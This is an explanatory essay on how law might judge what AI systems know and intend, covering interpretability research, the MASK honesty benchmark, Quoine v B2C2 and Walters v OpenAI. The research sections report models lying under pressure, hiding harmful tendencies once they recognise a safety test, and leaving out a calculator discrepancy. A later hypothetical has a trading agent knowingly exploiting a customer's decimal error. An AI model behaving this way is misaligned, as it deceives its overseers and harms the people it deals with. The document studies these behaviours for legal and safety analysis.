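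A model's statements may also change under pressure. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the MASK benchmark in 2025 to measure this. Researchers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it treats as true, then give it a reason to say something else. For example, a model might say in a neutral conversation that a company had recalled a product, then deny it when told to act as the company's press officer. MASK counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's earlier answer, so honest mistakes don't count. In these tests, larger models knew more facts but weren't more honest.

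This is like catching a witness in an inconsistent statement, and it has the same weakness. The two answers can't both be sincere, but we have to assume that the neutral one was. A model may also think it is playing a part, in which case its false statements aren't lies, just as an actor's lines aren't. And pressure can change what a model believes as well as what it says. When Mythos 5 retreated to complete certainty under questioning, it may or may not have changed its mind.

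The advantage of internal evidence over all of these is that it comes from a particular moment. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning that the calculator disagreed. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the moment it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy as it answered and hadn't been planning to deceive anyone. A second method, which traces how one part of Claude's computation influences another, suggested that Claude had worked out the sum before using the calculator and had relied on its own result. Courts care a great deal about the difference between noticing and planning but can rarely measure it in people.

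None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone. The best evidence comes from changing the facts and finding that the model's internal activity, statements and behavior all shift in the same direction. For example, we learned more from the banner that mostly stopped Opus 4.7 than from the model's own assurances.

### Words a model is ready to say

Levy's case for the consciousness test relies on the global workspace theory of consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the theory with two examples. Your brain adjusts your posture without your noticing, but you can describe a plan for where to shop and think it over. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division inside Claude.

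For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in an activation would affect the model's chance of producing it, either immediately or later on. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to remove effects peculiar to any one text and keep the patterns that generally make the model ready to produce that word. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives it uses, and the representations it finds the J-space. Applying the lens to an activation gives a list of words that the model is ready to produce but may never produce.

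For example, when Claude works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down the steps, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. These representations also affect what Claude does. While Claude was reading a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. It seems to have used the J-space to answer questions about the language, and information outside the J-space to continue the passage.

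Claude can also hold a concept in the J-space on request while copying unrelated text. When the researchers suppress the J-space, Claude still writes fluently but has trouble with multi-step reasoning. Yet the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations at any one stage, so most of the model's activity happens outside it.

The lens sometimes detected words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests. When the researchers removed the representations of these words, Claude could show harmful tendencies that it had previously concealed. This suggests that Claude's recognition of the test affected its behavior, which is better evidence that it used this knowledge than anything the natural language autoencoders provided about tests.

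Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the core results on a model from another developer. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory but has no strong opinion on whether to call it a global workspace. Patrick Butlin and his co-authors, most of them at the research group Eleos AI, see strong evidence that some representations are specially accessible. They are less sure that these form a single system, because each might have become accessible for a different reason.

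### A consciousness test for machines

Levy requires that the agent can easily recall the fact and that the fact is shaping what the agent does. Researchers can roughly check both in a language model by seeing whether the fact is in the J-space and whether removing it changes the model's behaviour. No one can check this much for the woman with the necklace. These checks give the consciousness test a functional counterpart in AI.

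The 26% figure doesn't meet this test by itself. The verbaliser describes the whole activation, most of which lies outside the J-space. Claude may therefore have been unable to report some of the suspicions the verbaliser found, and Levy would not count those towards blame.

The lens can also miss thoughts, because it works with single words or parts of words and may have no entry for a thought like "I don't have permission to do this". Even when a word appears, it doesn't establish what the model believes. If "fraud" appears while a model is reading an invoice, the model may have decided that the invoice is fraudulent or may only be wondering whether it is. Greenberg's stricter condition, that the agent must be an authority on its own state of mind, is even harder to meet if models give wrong accounts of how they do addition.

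No one yet knows how information gets into the J-space. If models filter information before it gets there, as King and Carruthers think people do, a company could train a model to keep awkward facts out, and that model would look innocent under the consciousness test.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude feels anything. Two of the commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory and think that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace. They still advise caution about comparing Claude with people, since it has no body and keeps no lasting memory of its conversations. It also does nothing between requests, whereas a brain is active even at rest.

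Butlin and his co-authors explain why finding a workspace in a language model might not be enough to show that it has experiences. Scientists developed the theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, and this comparison can't reveal a requirement that is met in both states. A living brain might be one such requirement. Butlin and his co-authors think the findings should make us take the possibility of experience in language models a little more seriously, but they remain highly uncertain.

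This matters for blame only if the reason for requiring consciousness is that the wrongdoer must be able to feel something. These experiments don't affect Sparrow's argument that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. But if we want to know whether an agent could have used what it knew to stop itself, we should look at the contents of its workspace.

### How much a flag proves

Suppose a detector for guilty knowledge catches 90% of the runs in which a model knew it was doing something wrong, and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. A prosecutor might tell the jury that the detector is at least 90% accurate.

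Now suppose that models have such knowledge in 10% of runs. Out of 1,000 runs, models have it in 100, and the detector flags 90 of those. It also flags 45 of the other 900. So only 90 of the 135 flags, or two in three, are correct.

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that something is more likely than not, and a flag that is right two times in three meets that standard on paper. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. They generally refuse to put a number on it, but the old saying that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests about 91%. To reach 91% in this example, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, so that it produced 9 false alarms for every 90 correct flags.

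How often a flag is right also depends heavily on how common guilty knowledge is. A flag is right about 95% of the time if models have guilty knowledge in half of all runs, but only about 15% of the time if they have it in 1% of runs. A detector that works well in a safety test designed to tempt models may therefore be nearly useless on ordinary traffic, where misconduct is rare.

Even a civil court should hesitate to rely on a flag alone. If 600 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed over the fence, a person picked at random from the crowd probably didn't pay, but it would be unfair to make that person pay damages without some evidence of what they did. A flag is better evidence because it depends on the particular run, but it still needs support from the model's reasoning or conduct. If a second detector with the same accuracy also flagged the run, the probability would rise from 67%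 to about 97%, but only if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. Detectors that read the same activations will probably make some of the same mistakes.

The imaginary detector is much better at ruling out knowledge than at establishing it. Only 10 of the 865 runs it doesn't flag involve knowledge, so the chance of knowledge in an unflagged run falls from 10% to about 1%. But if it caught only 15% of the runs that involve knowledge, which is about how often Anthropic's investigators found the hidden motive, the chance would fall only to 9%. A company's announcement that such a detector had found nothing would then be very weak evidence that its model didn't know.

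To measure such a detector's accuracy, researchers need runs in which they already know what the model knew. They currently get most of these by planting the knowledge themselves, as with the models trained to conceal a word. A detector that finds planted secrets may do worse on something a model noticed for itself during a task, so a court should want to see how the detector performs on cases like the one before the court.

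## Quoine v. B2C2: whose knowledge counts when software makes the contract

A court can ask what a programmer knew instead of what the program knew. Four of the five judges did this in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a civil dispute over who should keep the money from cryptocurrency trades that two computer systems had made with each other overnight. The outcome depended on knowledge, but no human had known about the trades when they happened.

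### A password change and a price of ten bitcoins

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where people traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the main market-maker there, meaning it constantly offered both to buy and to sell. A program read prices on other exchanges and placed these orders for Quoine. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so the program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. Quoine didn't notice because the alert for this failure was off.

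Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining orders. Late on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers, the firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita, no longer had enough collateral for the ether they had borrowed from Quoine. It automatically began buying ether for them, at the best price on offer, to repay the loans. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Pulsar's first purchases were near that price, and the next ones cost between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin per ether. By 11.52 p.m. GMT, the cheapest offers left were from the trading firm B2C2, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoins.

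The two customers paid B2C2 about 3,092.5 bitcoins for 309.25 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. At the dollar values B2C2's software used for its checks, B2C2 had sold about $15,000 worth of ether for $3.7 million. Pulsar had 13.5 bitcoins in its account, but the exchange debited more than 3,000 because nobody had designed a check on whether customers could pay. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing out that a completed order was "irreversible" under Quoine's terms.

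### Why it mattered what anyone knew

Quoine's main defence was that its customers had made a mistake. This defence usually fails because people who agree to a bad price are bound by it, but Singapore law makes an exception if the other side knew about the mistake. In the leading case, an employee accidentally changed the price of a $3,854 laser printer to $66 on a shop's websites, and by the next morning 784 people had ordered 4,086 of them. Some buyers, who had ordered hundreds of printers between them, sued to get them. They lost because they had known the price was an error.

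The exception has two versions. If one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a basic term such as the price, there was never a contract. Wilful blindness counts as knowledge here too. If that side didn't know but a reasonable person would have, a court can set the contract aside, provided there was also unconscionable conduct, such as sharp practice. The first version resembles the criminal law's category of knowledge, and the second is closer to negligence combined with bad behaviour.

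The mistake generally has to be about a term of the contract. In an English shipping case, a company settled a claim while mistaken about the date a ship had finished unloading. The other side noticed the mistake and kept quiet, but the settlement stood because the date was only a background fact.

B2C2 argued that only its knowledge at the moment of the contract counted, and it had none then. Two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, pointed out that on this view anyone who traded by computer would escape the exception. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor. The trial judge, Simon Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court, rejected both parties' arguments in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019).

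### The majority: ask the programmer

On appeal, Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, began by explaining how software can make a contract. A driver who puts money into a car-park machine makes a contract with the owner, even if the owner is asleep. Menon thought that people who trade by computer similarly agree in advance to whatever their programs do within their programmed limits, so they can't later ask a court to imagine a conversation they chose not to have.

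B2C2's program was also deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input. It did what it was programmed to do and could not develop its own responses, so a court has to look to the person who gave it the price of 10 bitcoins to find out why it offered ether at that price. Thorley had contrasted such software with a kitchen blender, where the relevant intention is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. The programmer's intention matters for a robot or trading software, because the person who turns it on hasn't decided what it will do.

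Low and Mik objected that a programmer would have to predict the future to know about a mistake that somebody else had yet to make. Menon replied that the programmer needn't foresee the details. In Menon's view, a court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The programmer's knowledge also counts up to the time of the contract, so he can't learn of a mistake after writing the program and leave it running to exploit the mistake.

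The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a founder of B2C2. His software normally based its prices on the best 20 orders on the exchange. To keep it working when there were none, he gave it an artificial "deep price" to fall back on. He first set this close to infinity, then at about 50 bitcoins for one ether, and in June 2016 he lowered it to 10. He said that 50 was so high that it would hardly ever work as a safeguard, and that he wanted a price that exchanges wouldn't reject. It also had to be good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

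Quoine suspected a trap, and B2C2 had changed its code on 13 April, the day of the password error. But Thorley accepted that this was a routine adjustment and that Boonen, whose firm traded on 15 exchanges, hadn't noticed anything wrong on Quoine's. Thorley also found that Boonen knew the orders might run out and that somebody might then pay 10 bitcoins, possibly because of an error. Boonen thought this unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how it might happen. He wanted B2C2 to profit if it did, which Thorley called opportunistic but not sinister. The Singapore Court of Appeal accepted these findings, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

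Boonen was aware of a remote possibility, which is much less than knowing. But Menon's question, taken literally, is lenient towards programmers. A programmer who expects nine out of ten buyers at his price to be making a mistake doesn't know that *only* mistaken buyers will accept it. Elsewhere in the judgment Menon put the test more loosely. There, it is enough that the programmer foresaw, or should have foreseen, that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it. Boonen passes this version too, and it seems better because the objection to such a program is that somebody built it to exploit people's mistakes.

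The majority's other reason was that the customers weren't mistaken about a term of the contract. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, and that was a mistake about a background fact, like the one about the date in the shipping case. Menon said this might be enough to defeat the argument about mistake, at least in its first version, so the rule about programmers may not have been necessary to the result.

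### Lord Mance: ask anyone who saw the trades

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked it to call urgently. He testified that when he first saw the trades, he checked for errors and then thought that something incredible must have happened in the market. Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, doubted that this thought could have lasted more than a second, since Boonen could see prices on 15 exchanges. The majority replied that the email came too late to show what Boonen had known before the trades. If anything, they thought the email helped him, because someone who had planned to exploit such an error would have been less surprised by the trades.

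Mance thought the email made the answer obvious. He would ask whether any reasonable trader who learned of the trades could have thought they were anything but the result of a gross error. If not, a court should be able to set the trades aside, as long as this didn't harm innocent third parties. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he didn't believe that traders had agreed to be bound by an obvious breakdown. He would have taken the same view if the breakdown had happened because a mouse ate one of the exchange's cables.

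Mance accepted that nobody at B2C2 knew about the mistake at midnight, but he found it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the money afterwards. He compared B2C2 to a man in one of his earlier cases, who bought a car and, through the seller's mistake, also got its valuable number plate. The man had done nothing wrong by receiving the plate, but he knew he hadn't paid for it, and Mance held that he couldn't keep the benefit for free. The dissent is therefore closer to the knowledge standard than it first appears, because B2C2 knew what had happened when it insisted on keeping the proceeds.

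The majority thought that Mance's imaginary trader was artificial and that people who choose to trade by computer without a final check should accept the results. They have a point about certainty, because other people may rely on a trade before anyone questions it. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these sales prevented a reversal, and Mance would let courts refuse to reverse a trade where innocent buyers would lose out.

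Mance seems to have the better answer on who should keep the money. B2C2 would have lost only a windfall, and it knew almost immediately that it was one. But his test would be a poor way to decide whether Boonen had cheated anyone, because what a trader would think the next morning is very weak evidence of what Boonen was trying to do ten months earlier.

### An agent that sets its own price

Suppose B2C2 replaces Boonen's program with an AI agent built on another company's language model, and an employee tells it to trade profitably. A customer offers 4 bitcoins for one ether when the going rate is 0.04. The agent writes in its chain of thought that the customer has probably misplaced the decimal point, and it accepts at once.

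The majority would look for the programmer and ask what that person knew. The engineers who trained the model may never have heard of B2C2, and the employee who wrote the instructions didn't know that this offer would come or how the agent would respond. If none of them knew about the mistake or meant to exploit one, B2C2 would keep the money. But if a human trader at B2C2 had noticed the same mistake and accepted the offer, the firm couldn't have enforced the contract, since an employee's knowledge normally counts as the company's. A firm would therefore do better using software to spot other people's errors than using a person.

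The rule fails here mainly because nobody chose this response, which would be true even with little randomness. Engineers can switch off most of the randomness in a language model, so that it nearly always gives the same output for the same input. The agent would then be more or less deterministic in the court's sense. Working back to the programmer made sense in Boonen's case because he had picked the number 10 himself. Thorley expected the law to develop further, particularly for artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

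Part of the majority's rule would still be useful, because Menon also counted what the person running a program learns before the contract. If B2C2's staff had read logs showing that the agent had profited from misplaced decimal points last week, and had left it running to make more money this way, their knowledge would count against the firm. A court might also say that any reasonable firm would expect an agent to exploit errors if its only instruction was to make money. But that version of the exception also requires unconscionable conduct, and in the printer case the court had said that nobody can act unconscionably without knowing the relevant facts. Menon noticed this tension but left it unresolved, so for now a firm that never read its agent's logs would be safer than one that did.

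Mance's test easily handles the decimal point error, since any trader would see it at once and it doesn't matter who or what accepted the offer. The test is less useful when the mistake is subtle. Suppose the agent infers from the timing of a customer's orders that the customer's software is using old prices, and overcharges that customer by 2% all night. A trader reviewing the trades in the morning would see nothing unusual, so the contracts would stand even though the agent had detected the mistake.

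To catch this, a court would have to give the imaginary trader all the information the agent had and ask what the trader would have concluded. The judges wouldn't need to decide whether an agent really has beliefs. But the agent might have been given thousands of pages containing a clue that it never used and that a patient human would have found. It would be harsh to treat the firm as if its agent had noticed. The court would then need evidence that the agent had used the clue, for example from re-running the agent without it.

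The mistake could also be the agent's. Suppose a shop's AI agent, rather than an employee, offers the $3,854 printer for $66, and a customer who realises this is an error orders a hundred. Nobody at the shop believed anything about that price. On the majority's reasoning, a court might say that the shop had only made a wrong assumption about how its software would behave, and let the customer keep the bargain despite knowing about the error. That seems a bad result, but a court could probably avoid it, because the majority stressed that both programs in *Quoine* had worked as they were meant to, and this agent hadn't.

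### Proposals for reform

Menon thought that legislation might eventually be better than court decisions if the law needed to be redesigned more fundamentally. The Law Commission of England and Wales, the official body that reviews the law there, has begun to discuss the wider problem. Its *AI and the Law* (2025) has a section on the "mental element", separate from those on causation and on who might be liable. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Commission's concern about cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does, the legal counterpart of a responsibility gap.

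The Law Commission's paper raises the "perhaps radical" option of giving AI systems some form of legal personality but makes no proposals for reform, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. The Commission adds that there would have to be some way to punish a system that committed a crime.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has issued a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, the taskforce sees autonomy as the important new feature of AI, meaning that a system's output is unpredictable, its reasoning is opaque, and its user has limited control over what it produces. Boonen's program was predictable and he could explain how it worked, so the majority's rule was designed for software very unlike the AI systems that worry the taskforce.

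If AI agents had legal personality, courts could consider the agent's knowledge instead of the programmer's, but they would still have to find out what the agent knew. Legal personality might even help B2C2, which could argue that the agent was a separate person whose knowledge shouldn't be attributed to the firm. A simpler reform would be to treat a firm as knowing whatever its agent had noticed when deciding whether the firm can enforce a bargain. At worst the firm would usually lose a profit it hadn't earned, so it would be reasonable to require only that the agent had more likely than not noticed the mistake. Convicting one of the firm's employees of fraud in this way would be much harder to justify, since the employee might not have known about the mistake.

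## Walters v. OpenAI: a false accusation with no human author

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel case that a Georgia court decided in May 2025, concerned words that nobody had chosen, unlike the price at which Maxime Boonen's software sold ether. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had generated a statement for a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The lawsuit was real, but it contained no such accusation.

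### What ChatGPT told the journalist

Walters hosts two nationally syndicated programmes and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights", according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. He was a spokesperson for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and the journalist, Fred Riehl, sat on its board. On 3 May 2023 Riehl wanted a summary of a lawsuit involving the foundation. The ABA Journal reports that he first asked ChatGPT to open a link to the case, and it answered that it couldn't. After more questions, it wrote that Walters was "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters wasn't a party to the lawsuit.

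Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes makes things up, or "hallucinates". He was sceptical from the start, confirmed within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI the following month.

Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, without giving reasons. After both sides had gathered evidence, OpenAI moved for summary judgment, which a court grants when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The court granted the motion on three separate grounds.

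### Why OpenAI won

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the person, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. Riehl himself had not believed ChatGPT's output, and Cason held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact without checking it. Such a reader had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than ChatGPT's information.

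This ground depends heavily on who was asking. A newspaper could hardly escape every libel suit by printing "some of our stories may be false" on its front page. Goldman's blog points out that if disclaimers are enough, nobody can sue over a hallucination. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks Cason's assumption about readers may become harder to sustain as people rely on AI for everyday and professional decisions. AEI, an American think tank, sees a benefit in the ruling because it gives companies a reason to be open about the flaws in their products. The ruling also benefits companies that find it cheaper to warn users about flaws than to fix them.

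Cason also ruled for OpenAI because Walters hadn't shown any fault. To prove negligence, he needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. He argued instead that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, since OpenAI would have to pay for any mistake, however hard it had tried to prevent it. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters didn't challenge this.

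Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. Courts can presume damage from some serious accusations, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

### Actual malice without an author

Cason also classed Walters as a public figure, at least on this subject. In American law, a public figure suing for libel in such a case must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The evidence must be clear and convincing, as OpenAI argued in a filing that Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* describes.

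Despite its name, actual malice depends on whether a reporter knew a story was false or thought it probably was, not on spite. A reporter who loathes a senator but honestly believes a false story about her hasn't acted with actual malice. The rule is therefore a version of the knowledge standard that includes recklessness but leaves out negligence. It lets people discuss public affairs without fearing that an honest mistake will ruin them.

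A court applying the rule looks for somebody's state of mind about a particular statement. At a newspaper, a reporter wrote the sentence and an editor probably read it. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentence about Walters or read it before Riehl did, so nobody there could have known that it was false or had doubts about it. OpenAI did know that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but an editor also knows that tomorrow's paper will probably contain one, and this doesn't make him reckless about every story in it.

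Cason relied instead on the fact that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce hallucinations and had warned users about them. This is less convincing as a general rule, because a newspaper with excellent fact-checkers can still print a story that its editor knows is false. That weakness made no difference here, but it would have mattered if someone at OpenAI had learned about the accusation and let ChatGPT keep repeating it.

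ChatGPT's answers to Riehl are weak evidence that it knew it was making the accusation up. It told him that it couldn't open the file, then described what the file said about Walters. If a law clerk did that without having found another copy, you would conclude that he was knowingly making it up, but only because you would assume that he meant his first remark and still remembered it. ChatGPT may have given its first answer because programs like it usually decline to open links, and its second because a summary usually follows a request for one, without detecting that the two conflicted.

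Researchers could try to find out whether ChatGPT "knew" the accusation was false by re-running the conversation or examining the model's activations, as they have done with Claude. Even clear evidence that it did wouldn't have been enough for Walters, because ChatGPT isn't a legal person and Cason had to decide what OpenAI knew.

### Stronger cases than Walters's

*Defamation in the AI Age*, a survey of American cases by the law firm Haynes Boone, calls *Walters* the first known thoroughly reasoned decision of its kind. The other cases it describes had produced no ruling on whether an AI company was liable. A technologist named Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million after its Bing search engine, using ChatGPT, confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The court sent the dispute to arbitration. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he had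 taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and they settled after four months.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company with 200 employees, has a much better case than Walters had. It sued Google in Minnesota in March 2025, after an AI summary in Google's search results said that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says customers left because of the summary. If so, people believed the statement and it damaged the company, so two of Cason's three grounds would be hard for Google to use. A court might also decide that the company isn't a public figure, in which case it would generally need to prove only negligence. When Haynes Boone wrote, the judges hadn't yet decided whether the case belonged in state or federal court.

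Several scholars have proposed better ways to handle such cases. Walters would have recovered nothing under any of their proposals, because he had lost nothing. It is more useful to suppose that Riehl had believed ChatGPT and published the story, and that Walters had then lost his sponsors.

### A defective product

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin think it is a mistake to look for malice in such a case. If liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by using software that has none. They think a chatbot that defames someone is more like a defective product than a reckless journalist, and they would hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability.

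They would therefore drop the actual malice requirement for AI output, even when the victim is a public figure. If the court required reasonable care, Walters would have to prove that the false statement harmed him and that OpenAI had neglected some sensible precaution, such as a filter that catches accusations of crime against named people when the model has no source for them. He could win with good evidence of both, but he would still lose with the evidence he actually brought, because Cason also considered negligence and found that he hadn't shown any.

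A court would also have to decide how much care is reasonable. Goldman's blog notes that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet it. Judges could avoid this problem by asking whether a safer design was available, regardless of what other companies were doing.

The main weakness of the proposal is its reason for dropping the actual malice rule. Ayres and Balkin say the rule protects human liberty, and that a program has no liberty and can't be frightened into silence. They are right about the program, but the company that runs it can be frightened into restricting what it says. If OpenAI had to pay for careless errors about politicians, it might stop ChatGPT from discussing any accusation against a politician, including true ones. That would depend on how well filters can separate true accusations from false ones, and on how large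 the damages would be.

### Intent as a legal tool

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues against ruling out intent in AI systems, because legal intent has never depended only on what went on in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and behaviour had seemed serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds of their own, of crimes that require intent.

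Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh several factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The court would then attribute the conduct to a person or company. Like Davis in his account of "algorithmic intent", they make no claim about consciousness.

Researchers have tested whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures, and whether they come up with negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. One false sentence about Walters shows neither behaviour, so a court would probably find that ChatGPT didn't intend to harm him. But Walters doesn't need to prove intent to harm, because actual malice concerns knowledge or recklessness about the truth. He would need to show that ChatGPT had a functional version of either one. He might do that by showing that ChatGPT had information indicating it had no basis for the accusation,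 and made it anyway.

The main weakness of this approach is that, if he succeeded, the court could treat OpenAI as reckless even though nobody there had been. Zehmer at least signed the agreement himself and could have refused. It also seems fair to protect a buyer who took him seriously. It is harder to justify finding a company at fault for something close to lying because of a state that nobody in the company shared or knew about.

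Functional intent is also hard to measure. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. They average the scores and sort systems into five levels, which are meant to show how much human oversight each system needs. They say nobody has validated the test yet.

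The score would be a poor guide to blame even if someone did. A system that scored zero for foresight and full marks for everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level, although it couldn't anticipate any of the harm it caused. The score also describes the system as a whole, and a system that usually plans well can still make an innocent mistake.

### Bob's garage and Alice's car

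To judge a particular act, courts would need a definition of intent that applies to individual actions. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer one based on cause and effect in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but that isn't why he lights it.

To find out what Bob intends, they imagine guaranteeing one of the results whatever he does. If this would make some other action just as good for him, he intended that result. In symbols, he intends an outcome *o* by doing *a* if there is an alternative *a′* such that

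EU(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed) ≥ EU(*a*),

where EU is how well he expects to do.

Suppose the insurance pays $50,000 and the garage is worth $20,000 to Bob. He gains $30,000 by burning it and nothing by leaving it alone. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would gain more by leaving the garage alone ($50,000), so he wouldn't burn it. He therefore intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain $30,000 by burning the garage and would still do it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

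This simple version fails when someone acts for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these alone would be enough. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of results that would together be enough, with none that could be left out. Each of her three reasons can belong to such a set, but the newsletter the charity starts sending her can't.

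The definition depends on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't intend this death, because he doesn't know who the pedestrian is and isn't trying to hit anyone.

Researchers may not know what an AI system believes, but they can change its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answer about intent as knowing the system's beliefs would, provided the system would always make the best choice in the changed situations and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems often don't meet these conditions, so the test could mistake poor reasoning for a lack of intent.

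Ward and colleagues deliberately cover only direct intent, which means aiming at a result. Their definition does not account for Bob's certainty that the car will burn. Ashton, whose work they build on, draws on criminal law to define both direct intent and oblique intent, which covers side effects.

For Ashton, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action could cause it, and aims at it. As with purpose under the *Model Penal Code*, the result needn't be likely. One way to identify the aim is to ask what the agent would have done if the action couldn't produce the result. Bob would have left the garage alone if his policy had lapsed, but he would have burned it even if Alice had parked somewhere else.

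An agent obliquely intends a result if it is aiming at something else and believes the result is almost certain to follow. Ashton makes an exception for an agent that is trying to prevent the result, such as a robot surgeon operating on a patient who will probably die. Bob is not trying to prevent the car's destruction, so he obliquely intends it.

Oblique intent is close to acting knowingly under the *Model Penal Code*, but it covers some cases that the Code's definition doesn't. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to claim the insurance, and thinks it has only a one in ten chance of going off. He isn't practically certain that anyone will die, so he doesn't act knowingly under the Code. On Ashton's definition, he obliquely intends the deaths because they are almost certain if his plan works.

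Under Ashton's definitions, whether ChatGPT intended to accuse Walters is a separate question from whether it intended to say something false. If we generously assume it was trying to give Riehl an answer he would find useful, it didn't directly intend to accuse Walters, because it would have had the same reason to answer if someone else had been about to accuse him anyway. It may still have obliquely intended to say something false. If it had registered that it hadn't seen the lawsuit, it should have been almost certain that a detailed description would contain mistakes. But the definitions assume that a system has some model of what its actions cause and prefers some outcomes to others, which may not have been true of the ChatGPT of 2023 in any useful sense.

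Neither definition covers recklessness, which is enough for actual malice. Someone who repeats an accusation that he thinks is 40% likely to be false isn't trying to spread a falsehood or almost certain that he's spreading one, but he may well be reckless. Ashton explains that recklessness is harder to define for a machine because it requires an outside standard of how much risk is acceptable, and that standard changes with the seriousness of the harm.

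### Using the system as evidence about its makers

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose studying an AI system to learn about the people behind it. They compare AI systems to slaves in Roman law, who couldn't be liable themselves but could make their masters liable. If a slave traded with a fund his master had given him to manage, the master was generally liable up to the value of the fund. If the slave acted on his master's orders, the master was liable for the full amount.

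They would look at three features of an AI system. They treat its pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for the standard of care. They would then draw a graph of how the developers, deployers, users and AI systems affected one another, and use it to divide the blame among the people and companies. (Other researchers have used causal models to calculate degrees of blame.)

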